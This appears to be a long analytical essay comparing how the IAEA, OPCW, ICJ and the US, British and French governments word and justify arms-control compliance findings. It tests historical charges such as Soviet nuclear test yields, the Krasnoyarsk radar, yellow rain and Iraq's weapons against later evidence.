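The IAEA Board took up the Syrian case two weeks after the secretariat's report. In the preamble to *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the Board repeated that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but it omitted the qualifier when it found that Syria's "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" was a breach. It reported Syria to the UN Security Council.

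The word disappeared partly because the Board has no formal grade between compliance and non-compliance. It can express concern and demand cooperation without finding non-compliance, as it did with Iran in four resolutions between 2020 and mid-2024. The secretariat's judgement of how strong the evidence was remains in the record.

After Assad fell, Syria's new government let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors back in. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly as fuel rods, and that the agency still called the building at Deir el-Zour "very likely" a reactor. *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Liechtenstein, 2026) quotes firmer wording from the same confidential report, in which the agency was "able to establish" that the old government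 had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities, including the reactor. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (European Union, 2026) notes that Syria had by then supplied the missing accounts and design information, which is how a state can remedy an old failure to declare.

#### Iran since June 2025

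The Board's resolution on Iran, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), has three findings with different legal bases:

- Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.
- The agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.
- The Director General's inability to provide assurance raised questions for the Security Council.

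The IAEA Board counted only Iran's failure to cooperate as non-compliance. It did not find that Iran had diverted any material or was making a weapon. The State Department had charged Iran on much the same basis in its April 2025 report, but it had also listed the missing design information as part of the violation. The Board put the missing information in the preamble and in a separate reminder of Iran's duty. In a reply circulated by the IAEA, Iran said it honoured its commitments under the agreement.

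Nineteen governments voted for the resolution on 12 June 2025. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 governments abstained and two did not vote, DW reported. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Although the Board had called for a diplomatic solution, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

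The Board's founding statute requires it to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but in Iran's case a majority of the Board decided when to do so. The four governments behind the resolution acknowledged the requirement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), and also that the Board had put off the report at successive meetings to give Iran time. On 10 June 2026, in a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the Board recalled its finding and again put off the report. It voted to refer Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions.

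UN sanctions had returned by then through a separate procedure from the 2015 nuclear deal. According to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*, Denmark's representative supported their return as a consequence of Iran's non-compliance. The Board's referral has achieved little. The Security Council met on 27 October 2026, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites in November.

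Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador added that the 2025 attacks had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". That may excuse some of Iran's conduct since then, but the non-compliance finding rests on earlier failures. The excuse is also weaker for facilities that were not attacked. The IAEA counted 13 of these, and as of its June 2026 report it had recently inspected only the Bushehr power plant.

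### "Reasonable grounds" at the OPCW

Until 2018 the OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could report whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. That June, member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible. Its Investigation and Identification Team states a conclusion when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" it, and describes this as the usual standard for international fact-finding bodies.

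"Reasonable grounds" has a more exact meaning in criminal law. At the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, judges need "reasonable grounds" to issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. In 2010 the court's appeals judges held that, at the warrant stage, guilt need not be the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. If the OPCW's investigators used the phrase in the same sense, they could name a culprit while another reasonable explanation remained.

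They seem to have gone further than that over Douma, a Syrian town where a chlorine attack killed 43 people on 7 April 2018. The team reported in January 2023 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings. It had evaluated 70 environmental and medical samples and 66 witness statements, and used satellite images, models of how the gas spread and simulations of how the cylinders fell.

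The main dispute was over where the cylinders came from. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, had written in an internal paper, leaked in 2019, that people had more probably placed them by hand. Syria and Russia also argued that rebels had staged the attack. The team followed up these alternatives and reported that it could get no concrete information to support them. Syria and Russia rejected its conclusion, but the team published its reasoning, so readers can see which physical claims they would have to refute.

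The team reports to the member states, which decide what to do. It cannot itself find a state in non-compliance. Its first report, in April 2020, attributed three attacks in 2017 to the Syrian air force. The OPCW's Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights. A fairly modest standard of proof is easier to defend for the team's reports because governments must still weigh them before acting.

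### What the International Court of Justice requires

The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, gives binding judgments that cannot be appealed. It requires stronger evidence for graver charges. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain sued Albania after mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors. Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. The court said that such a grave charge against a state required a degree of certainty that the evidence did not provide.

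The court still held Albania responsible. It inferred that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, so Albania had a duty to warn ships. The State Department and the IAEA have likewise faulted Iran for what it failed to report or explain.

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), a genocide case, the court stated its standard more fully. Claims of "exceptional gravity" require "fully conclusive" evidence that the act happened and that the state was responsible for it. For the claim that Serbia breached its duty to prevent genocide, the court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

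In 2003 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not produced enough evidence to justify its attacks on Iranian oil platforms. The US Navy had destroyed the platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States pleaded self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had carried out the attacks that prompted the strikes. In one of them, a mine damaged an American frigate. Other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those on mines found aboard an Iranian vessel, which the court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that her colleagues had never stated what standard of proof they were applying.

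An intelligence agency might well have called the conclusion "very likely" on the same evidence. Governments accuse one another of violations on weaker evidence than the court requires, and few arms control agreements let the accused state take the matter to court.

### British and French national assessments

Britain has a probability scale for its intelligence analysts. Its terms are remote chance (up to 5 per cent), highly unlikely (10 to 20), unlikely (25 to 35), realistic possibility (40 to 50), likely or probable (55 to 75), highly likely (80 to 90) and almost certain (95 and above). Unlike the American scale, it leaves gaps between the bands so that analysts do not argue over small differences, such as that between 79 and 81 per cent.

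On 12 March 2018, eight days after the Salisbury poisoning, Theresa May told Parliament that it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. She meant either that the Russian state had attacked the Skripals or that it had lost control of its nerve agent, and she gave the Russian government until the next day to explain. On 14 March, she said there was "no alternative conclusion" except that the Russian state was guilty of attempted murder. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats.

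The new charge was both narrower and firmer. A deliberate attack cannot be more probable than "a deliberate attack or a loss of control" on the same evidence, so the greater confidence required new evidence. The main public development in those two days was that Russia had offered no explanation. That made a loss of control less likely, because a government innocent of the attack would have had some reason to admit one, but it did not make a deliberate attack certain. In April, Mark Sedwill, May's national security adviser, returned to "highly likely" in a letter to NATO that set out some of the intelligence. The letter probably reflects what British analysts believed better than the firmer charge does.

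Russian officials repeatedly mocked the English phrase "highly likely", treating any admission of doubt as proof that a government had no case. The US State Department later stated without qualification in its 2022 reports that Russia had used chemical weapons twice in recent years, in Salisbury and against Navalny, as the Arms Control Association noted.

France occasionally publishes "national assessments" drawn from declassified intelligence, without a numerical confidence scale. After a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, French officials said laboratory analysis matched the sarin to that in an unexploded grenade a helicopter had dropped on another town in 2013. Both samples contained hexamine, a chemical the officials associated with the Syrian government's production method.

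France's case over Douma a year later was more circumstantial. On 14 April 2018, a week after the attack, France said that, beyond any possible doubt, a chemical attack had taken place, and that there was "no plausible scenario" other than an attack by Syrian forces. French laboratories had not yet analysed any samples. Officials relied on videos, photographs, witness accounts and intelligence about Syrian operations, and ruled out other explanations. American, British and French forces struck Syria the same day.

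The OPCW team took almost five years to reach much the same conclusion about Douma as France, and worded it more cautiously. France had to justify a military decision within days, so it had reason to move quickly and to sound certain. Readers can therefore infer little about the amount of evidence from the strength of the wording.

### Russian and Chinese counter-charges

Moscow and Beijing regularly reject American findings. After the 2021 compliance report came out, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova complained of false accusations, a lack of conclusive evidence and "suppression of Washington's own imperfect compliance" (Bugos and Masterson, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, 2021). International bodies sometimes support part of these objections. For example, the test ban treaty's organisation disputed the 2020 report's claim that China had interfered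 with data from monitoring stations.

Russia and China also make charges of their own. Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and in 2022 it became the first country to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia requested, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The UN's disarmament chief had said that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had no mandate or capacity to investigate, so her statement did not clear the United States.

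China's complaints about American biological research overlap with Russia's. One of them concerns a public decision, the United States' 2001 rejection of a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose legitimate secrets. They may have been right, but the United States helped keep the treaty without inspections and now reports "concerns" about China under it.

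### How the United States grades itself

In its 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department says that when other countries formally raise a "legitimate" concern about American conduct, the United States reviews the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". American officials decide which concerns are legitimate, and the wording suggests that they expect to find compliance before they start the review. The Defense Department's own review groups oversee its compliance. Some American claims have outside support, though, since the OPCW verified the destruction of the country's declared chemical weapons.

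The United States is accused of a double standard, excusing in itself what it condemns in others. Chemical weapons are a good test of this accusation because the facts are not in dispute. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to destroy its stockpile by 2007. The deadline was extended to April 2012, but the United States did not finish until July 2023.

Spring and Dodge (2012), in *The Folly of the State Department's Assessment of U.S. Arms Control Compliance*, accused the Obama administration of covering this up. They wrote for the Heritage Foundation and wanted the United States to leave the convention, so they had little reason to be generous. The accusation was also a little unfair, because the 2012 edition covered 2011, before the deadline passed. But their point holds for later years. The 2021 edition stated that the United States had complied with "all of its obligations"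 in 2020, although it still had chemical weapons eight years after the deadline.

The United States has a defence for missing the deadline for destroying its chemical weapons. It had declared its stockpile and was destroying it in front of inspectors, at great expense. In December 2011 the OPCW's members voted 101 to 1 to let the countries that would miss the deadline continue destroying their stockpiles under extra reporting and inspection. Russia missed the same deadline and finished in 2017. Ifft counts missed deadlines as technical violations.

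But the State Department's definition of a violation makes no exception for good faith or minor breaches. The United States was almost eleven years late in destroying its own chemical weapons when, in January 2023, it found Russia noncompliant partly for failing to reschedule a New START meeting within 45 days. Russia had refused to meet, while the United States had missed a deadline. That difference in intent is real, but it does not change the finding under the department's definition. Unless American lawyers read the 2011 vote as changing the obligation itself, the United States should have found itself in violation, and the charge of double standards is fair in this case.

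The department's treatment of a second treaty is more defensible than it first appears. In December 2023, the United States suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, citing a fundamental change of circumstances, although it had rejected Russia's use of the same doctrine to justify suspending New START. But Russia had already left the European treaty, which limited its forces along with everyone else's. The law of treaties also bars a state from relying on a change caused by its own breach of an international obligation, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused much of the change Russia cited when it suspended New START.

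Unpaid dues to the OPCW will again test the United States' assessment of its own compliance. The country has not paid the $17 million it owes for 2026, about a fifth of the organisation's budget. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a letter in which 19 specialists warn that the shortfall may force the OPCW to cancel inspections. Ifft counts unpaid contributions among technical violations, and the United States could report the non-payment as one in its compliance report on 2026 with very little diplomatic difficulty.

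Zakharova conflates whether Washington judges itself fairly with whether Russia broke its agreements. A lenient self-assessment does not make American findings about other countries false, but it does give foreign governments a reason to ask for evidence instead of relying on Washington's word.

The table compares the standards by what each body has published or done.

| Body | Typical wording | Standard of proof | Who decides | What the finding triggers |
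|---|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | "Violation", "compliance concern" | None published | Secretary of State, with the intelligence director's concurrence | Report to Congress; for violations, Treasury names contributors |
| IAEA secretariat | "Very likely", cannot "provide assurance" | Reasonable inference from all available information | Director General | Report to the Board |
| IAEA Board | "Non-compliance" | None stated | Vote of 35 governments | Report to the Security Council, which the Board can delay |
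| OPCW investigation team | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Reasonable grounds | The team's investigators | Report to member states, which can suspend a state's rights |
| International Court of Justice | "Fully conclusive" | High certainty for grave charges | Judges | Binding judgment |
| British government | "Highly likely" | 80–90% on the analysts' scale | Ministers, advised by intelligence officials | Nothing automatic; expulsions in 2018 |
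| French government | "No plausible scenario" other than guilt | None published | Government, from declassified intelligence | Nothing automatic; air strikes in 2018 |

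## Earlier accusations checked against later evidence

Outsiders can check a compliance finding only if better evidence turns up later, and for most findings it never does. The charges that President Reagan sent to Congress in January 1984 are a partial exception. Within six years, Soviet leaders had admitted one breach and let American scientists measure a nuclear test on Soviet soil. In 1992, Russia's president confirmed another.

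The table gives the wording of all seven findings in the fact sheet at the Reagan Library.

| Issue | Agreement | Wording of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, toxin and chemical weapons | Biological Weapons Convention; 1925 Geneva Protocol | "repeatedly violated" |
| Notice of the Zapad-81 military exercise | Helsinki Final Act (a political commitment) | "violated" |
| Radar near Krasnoyarsk | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | "almost certainly" a violation |
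| Encryption of missile test data | SALT II | "a violation" |
| SS-X-25, a second new type of missile | SALT II | "probable violation" |
| SS-16 missiles at Plesetsk | SALT II | "probable violation" |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | "likely violation" |

Officials wrote that the evidence on the SS-16 and the nuclear tests was ambiguous and that they could not reach a definitive conclusion. The State Department would probably report both as concerns today.

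In the finding on biological, toxin and chemical weapons, officials accused the Soviet Union of having an offensive biological weapons programme. They also accused it of involvement in making, transferring and using the toxins and other lethal agents that, according to the administration, had been used in Laos, Kampuchea (now Cambodia) and Afghanistan. They stated both claims without qualification, but only the first has held up well.

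Moscow's replies did not help outsiders tell accurate charges from inaccurate ones. When Reagan made nine charges in December 1985, the Soviet news agency Tass called them an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*. The nine included the radar, which Soviet leaders later admitted was a violation, and the nuclear tests, which probably were not violations.

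### Soviet nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to the treaty until September 1990. Weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

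The dispute was about how powerful the Soviet explosions were, which American officials had to estimate from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union. Nobody doubted that the explosions had happened, because stations all over the world easily detect blasts of that size.

#### How seismologists estimate yield

Seismologists usually start with the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the Earth and reaches distant stations first. They measure the largest ground movement in its first few seconds and divide it by the period of the wave. The magnitude, *m*, is the base-10 logarithm of the result plus a correction for distance, averaged over many stations. To get from magnitude to yield, they use a formula of this form:

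*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

*Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants worked out from explosions of known yield. The United States had derived its constants from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The government kept its constants secret, as Congress's research office on technology noted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). But the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes published his own. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives this formula for the south-western part of Shagan River, the main Soviet site for large tests, in Kazakhstan:

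*m* = 4.483 + 0.787 log *Y*

He put the difference between that site and Nevada, known as the bias, at 0.351 magnitude units. The same explosion in similar rock in Nevada would therefore follow:

*m* = 4.132 + 0.787 log *Y*

An explosion of 150 kt at Shagan River has a magnitude of about 6.20. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude gives about 420 kt, nearly three times the legal limit. The formula overestimates every yield at Shagan River by the same factor, 10^(0.351/0.787), or about 2.8. With a bias of 0.35 and a slope of 0.75, the factor would be 2.9.

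The bias arises because the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves passing through it, while the older, colder rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits them strongly. Surface waves largely bypass the hot zone. When seismologists compared the two kinds of wave at each site, they found that Nevada's P waves were too weak by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

American scientists had seen the same effect in one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80 kt device called Longshot on an Alaskan island. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula gave it a yield of 300 kt, 3.75 times the actual yield.

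#### Half a correction

When the treaty's 150 kt limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating yields needed a correction for bias. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure it did not underestimate a Soviet explosion.

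With Sykes's constants, applying half the correction still leaves yield estimates about 1.7 times too high. A legal test of 100 kt would look like 167 kt, and any test above about 90 kt would appear to break the limit. The panel had reduced the risk of missing a breach by increasing the risk of a false charge. That can be sensible for a military planner preparing for the worst, but an official deciding whether to accuse a state needs the most likely yield. Van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for the accusations of "likely" violations that the government made from 1981 to 1990.

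Critics of the treaty saw the correction as political. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced it to avoid challenging Moscow over tests that had appeared to be about 300 kt. The timing was convenient for an administration that wanted a complete test ban, but Longshot had shown the need for a correction nine years before the treaty was signed. The size of the correction determined whether such a test looked legal. On Sykes's figures, a reading of 300 kt falls to about 107 kt with the full correction and about 180 kt with half of it.

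The government raised the correction several times as evidence accumulated. Seismologists also reduced the random error by combining P waves with surface waves and waves trapped in the Earth's crust. Evernden and Marsh, a government geophysicist and a defence analyst, argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) that failure to allow properly for the two sites' geology had produced "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating". Yet the official finding of a likely violation remained.

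#### Uncertainty treated as evidence of cheating

Even with the right correction, estimates for individual tests scatter around the true yield. In the 1980s officials put the uncertainty at a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150 kt explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kt. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on testing, told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might therefore have been as large as 300 kt.

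A 300 kt explosion would give a reading within the 150 kt limit only about once in 40 times. For a 200 kt explosion the chance is about one in five, but a cheating government could not choose which way the error fell. If the random errors are independent, the chance that five 200 kt tests would all look legal is well under one in a thousand, so repeated cheating would have shown up even though a single violation might not.

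If a country tests right up to the limit, about half of its largest tests should have estimated yields slightly above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kt if analysts used a low correction. The same method gave estimates above the limit for roughly as many American tests.

Some officials treated the uncertainty as evidence of a violation. In June 1988 William Burns, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "That is why we say that it is likely" the Soviets were violating the treaty, he said. By this reasoning, any state that is hard to monitor is a probable violator, but poor monitoring only justifies saying that the evidence is insufficient.

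A better argument for the charge was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan became markedly more powerful in the late 1970s. If the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit before then, it must have been exceeding it afterwards. But Sykes later calculated that no explosion at Shagan River between the treaty's start and June 1979 was larger than 120 kt. The early tests were therefore below the limit, and Soviet designers could increase their yields without breaking it. They may also have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

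#### The joint experiment of 1988

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The Americans used CORRTEX, which relies on an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the device. The spreading shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and scientists estimate the yield from how quickly it shortens.

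According to press reports that Sykes cites, the American and Soviet on-site measurements of the Soviet explosion of 14 September 1988 were 115 and 122 kt. These agreed with seismic estimates that used the full correction. For an explosion of that size, the Nevada formula would have given about 330 kt without any correction and about 200 kt with half the correction.

CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kt, which was over the limit. Soviet seismologists put it at 140 kt. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty. This was reasonable, since CORRTEX could easily be wrong by 30 per cent, but critics wanted American officials to make the same allowance for measurement error when they judged Soviet tests.

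The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five earlier tests, which Washington refused to release. Soviet scientists published figures for other explosions in 1989. Sykes checked the figures for three of the largest explosions at Shagan River against a formula he had derived without using them, and found close agreement. This agreement makes it unlikely that the Soviet figures were false.

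He estimated that five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 were above 150 kt, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kt, all within the margin of error. He could not rule out a breach of 10 per cent or less. The estimate of 170 kt was for a test in October 1984, which earlier calculations by Sykes and colleagues had put at 140 kt. The method was still too imprecise to identify a slight breach, but it could detect a large one, since an explosion in July 1973, before the treaty, stood out clearly at 193 kt.

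Many of these sources are connected. Gregory van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel, and Christopher Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the Senate in 1987 that its statistical study had found Soviet tests consistent with the 150 kt limit. This conclusion carries particular weight because the laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and relied on testing.

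In February 1990 the first Bush administration replaced the finding of a "likely" violation with a statement that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the limit. The administration retreated from the charge without admitting that the charge had been wrong. Later evidence indicates that the charge was most probably false, because any excess was slight and the two sides had agreed to tolerate occasional slight, unintended breaches.

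### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty of 1972 required new early-warning radars to be built on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a large radar deep inland could also help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. Radars for tracking objects in space could be built anywhere.

In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Soviet diplomats said it was for tracking objects in space and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was operating. Its location and direction were clear, so the remaining factual question was its purpose.

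Koch and colleagues point out that the radar's design, position and direction were poorly suited to space tracking, and that even critics of Reagan's compliance policy were unconvinced by the Soviet explanation. In *Radar Violation*, a letter in the Los Angeles Times, a board member of the Arms Control Association recalls that Robert McNamara, George Kennan and two other prominent supporters of arms control had called the radar a violation in 1984. They had no wish to discredit the treaty, so their agreement made the charge more credible.

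The administration's wording became firmer over time, from "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 to a violation in February 1985 and a "significant violation of a central element" of the treaty in December 1988. Members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 thought the radar was meant for early warning but was not yet complete enough to be a breach. Reading the rule that way would have defeated much of its purpose, because such radars took five to seven years to build and the United States wanted to detect an illegal defence long before it was ready.

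Mikhail Gorbachev's government at first offered to stop building the radar if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and England, and he later proposed turning the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Dismantling began the following spring.

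Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, but Koch and colleagues do not believe him, because he had signed internal guidance on the radar in November 1987. The guidance, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, answers the American accusation partly by citing the radar in Greenland. The Soviet radar's position and direction already supported the charge before the confession. This matters because a government seeking better relations might in theory confess to something it had not done.

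The Soviet admission confirmed the American charge that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal, but did not settle why the Soviet Union had built it there. From 1985 the administration also said that the radar and other activities suggested that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide missile defence. This more alarming suspicion remains unproven. American defence officials thought the site was ideal for directing such a defence, but former Soviet officials say that they needed the radar to close a gap in early warning, and that they chose Krasnoyarsk because building on permafrost at Norilsk, farther north, would have cost more.

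### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1984, the main public evidence for a Soviet biological weapons programme was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found plausible.

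Better evidence came from people who had worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a large secret effort in nominally civilian laboratories. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the civilian network, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account.

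Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk to investigate the outbreak. In 1994 he and his colleagues published a map of where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line, a pattern that infected meat would not have produced.

The 1984 American charge that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme was right, and the programme was much larger than American officials had believed. It employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on smallpox and plague as well as anthrax. American agencies had largely missed the civilian half. Officials can therefore be justifiably confident that a breach exists even when they know little about its size. Russia's later admission covers only the Soviet period and does not confirm the current American finding that Russia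 still has an offensive programme.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them from the Hmong minority, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some of them. An American laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons produced by moulds, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins to its allies, and in 1984 it repeated the charge without qualifying it with a word such as "probably".

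Meselson and several colleagues concluded instead that the yellow spots on leaves and rocks were bee droppings. The spots consisted mostly of pollen, and the grains had lost their protein, as they do when bees digest them. Wild honeybees in the region sometimes defecate together in flight, and members of the team experienced such a shower in Thailand in 1984.

British and American military laboratories tested many more samples but did not confirm the original results. American officials questioned refugees in Thailand again and found that many of the refugees' accounts were inconsistent or second-hand.

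None of this rules out an attack. Bee droppings do not account for every reported illness, and some tests found toxins in samples from people who said they were victims. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reanalysed declassified government records and found support for the original charge. Other specialists still think the charge was a mistake.

The claim that yellow rain carried Soviet toxins now looks weak, but whether anyone used some other chemical against the Hmong is harder to settle. New evidence is unlikely to resolve that question without reliable samples taken soon after an alleged attack. The charge is therefore unproven, and "repeatedly violated" was much too strong for the evidence. Officials put it in the same sentence as the charge about the biological weapons programme, so readers could not tell that the yellow rain charge was much weaker.

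### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

The public charge against Iraq came from intelligence estimates rather than the annual compliance report. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, along with missiles with a range over 150 km. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". They expressed high confidence in this and in the judgement that Iraq was continuing its nuclear programme.

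In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented much of the US case against Iraq to the Security Council as fact. He cited satellite images, intercepted conversations and informants. One informant, codenamed Curveball, had described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence handled him, so American analysts relied on German reports of what he said. Officials also argued that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

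Iraq said it had already destroyed its weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the evidence for a revived nuclear programme compelling, and specialists at the Energy Department thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for artillery rockets. UN inspectors returned in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found neither stockpiles nor signs of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and its partners invaded that month.

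After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned Iraqi officials. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The group found some old chemical munitions but no militarily significant stockpile. Curveball's account was false, and the group found no sign of a biological weapons programme after the mid-1990s.

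The agencies had some reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden its biological programme from inspectors until 1995. It had also secretly destroyed many weapons without keeping records that would satisfy the UN. Analysts took the gaps in Iraq's account as a sign that the weapons still existed, and when they could not find them, they assumed that Iraq was hiding them well. This left almost no evidence that could have changed their minds. The State Department was more careful in its 2025 finding on China, where it treated a lack of proof that an old programme had ended as insufficient information.

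Koch and colleagues describe Iraq's violations as "real and apparent". At least two were real. Inspectors found in early 2003 that Iraq's Al-Samoud 2 missile exceeded the 150 km limit, and Iraq began to destroy its stock. Iraq had also failed to make the complete declarations that the Security Council required. A charge limited to these violations would have been correct. The central accusation, that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme, was false, although the agencies had high confidence in it.

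### Why these cases do not give an error rate

| Charge | Stated certainty | Main later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests above 150 kt | "Likely" | Better seismic correction; on-site measurements in 1988 | Most probably false |
| Illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk | "Almost certainly", later unqualified | Soviet admission in 1989 | Correct; purpose disputed |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | Unqualified | Defectors; Russian admission in 1992 | Correct; scale underestimated |
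| Toxin attacks in South-East Asia | Unqualified | Pollen studies; failed attempts to confirm the toxins | Unproven and still disputed |
| Iraqi weapons stockpiles and nuclear programme | "High confidence" | Search after the 2003 invasion | False |

Two charges in the table were right and two were wrong, if yellow rain is left out and the charge about nuclear tests is counted as wrong. Four charges are too few to show how often American charges are false. Even if they were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. The tally also depends on how the charges are divided, since treating Iraq's missiles as a separate charge would add a correct one.

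A larger problem is that these cases are not typical. Each was important enough for people to keep investigating, and most of the answers came only after extraordinary events: Gorbachev's change in Soviet policy, the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the occupation of Iraq. Most accused governments never open their laboratories or archives, so most charges get no comparable test.

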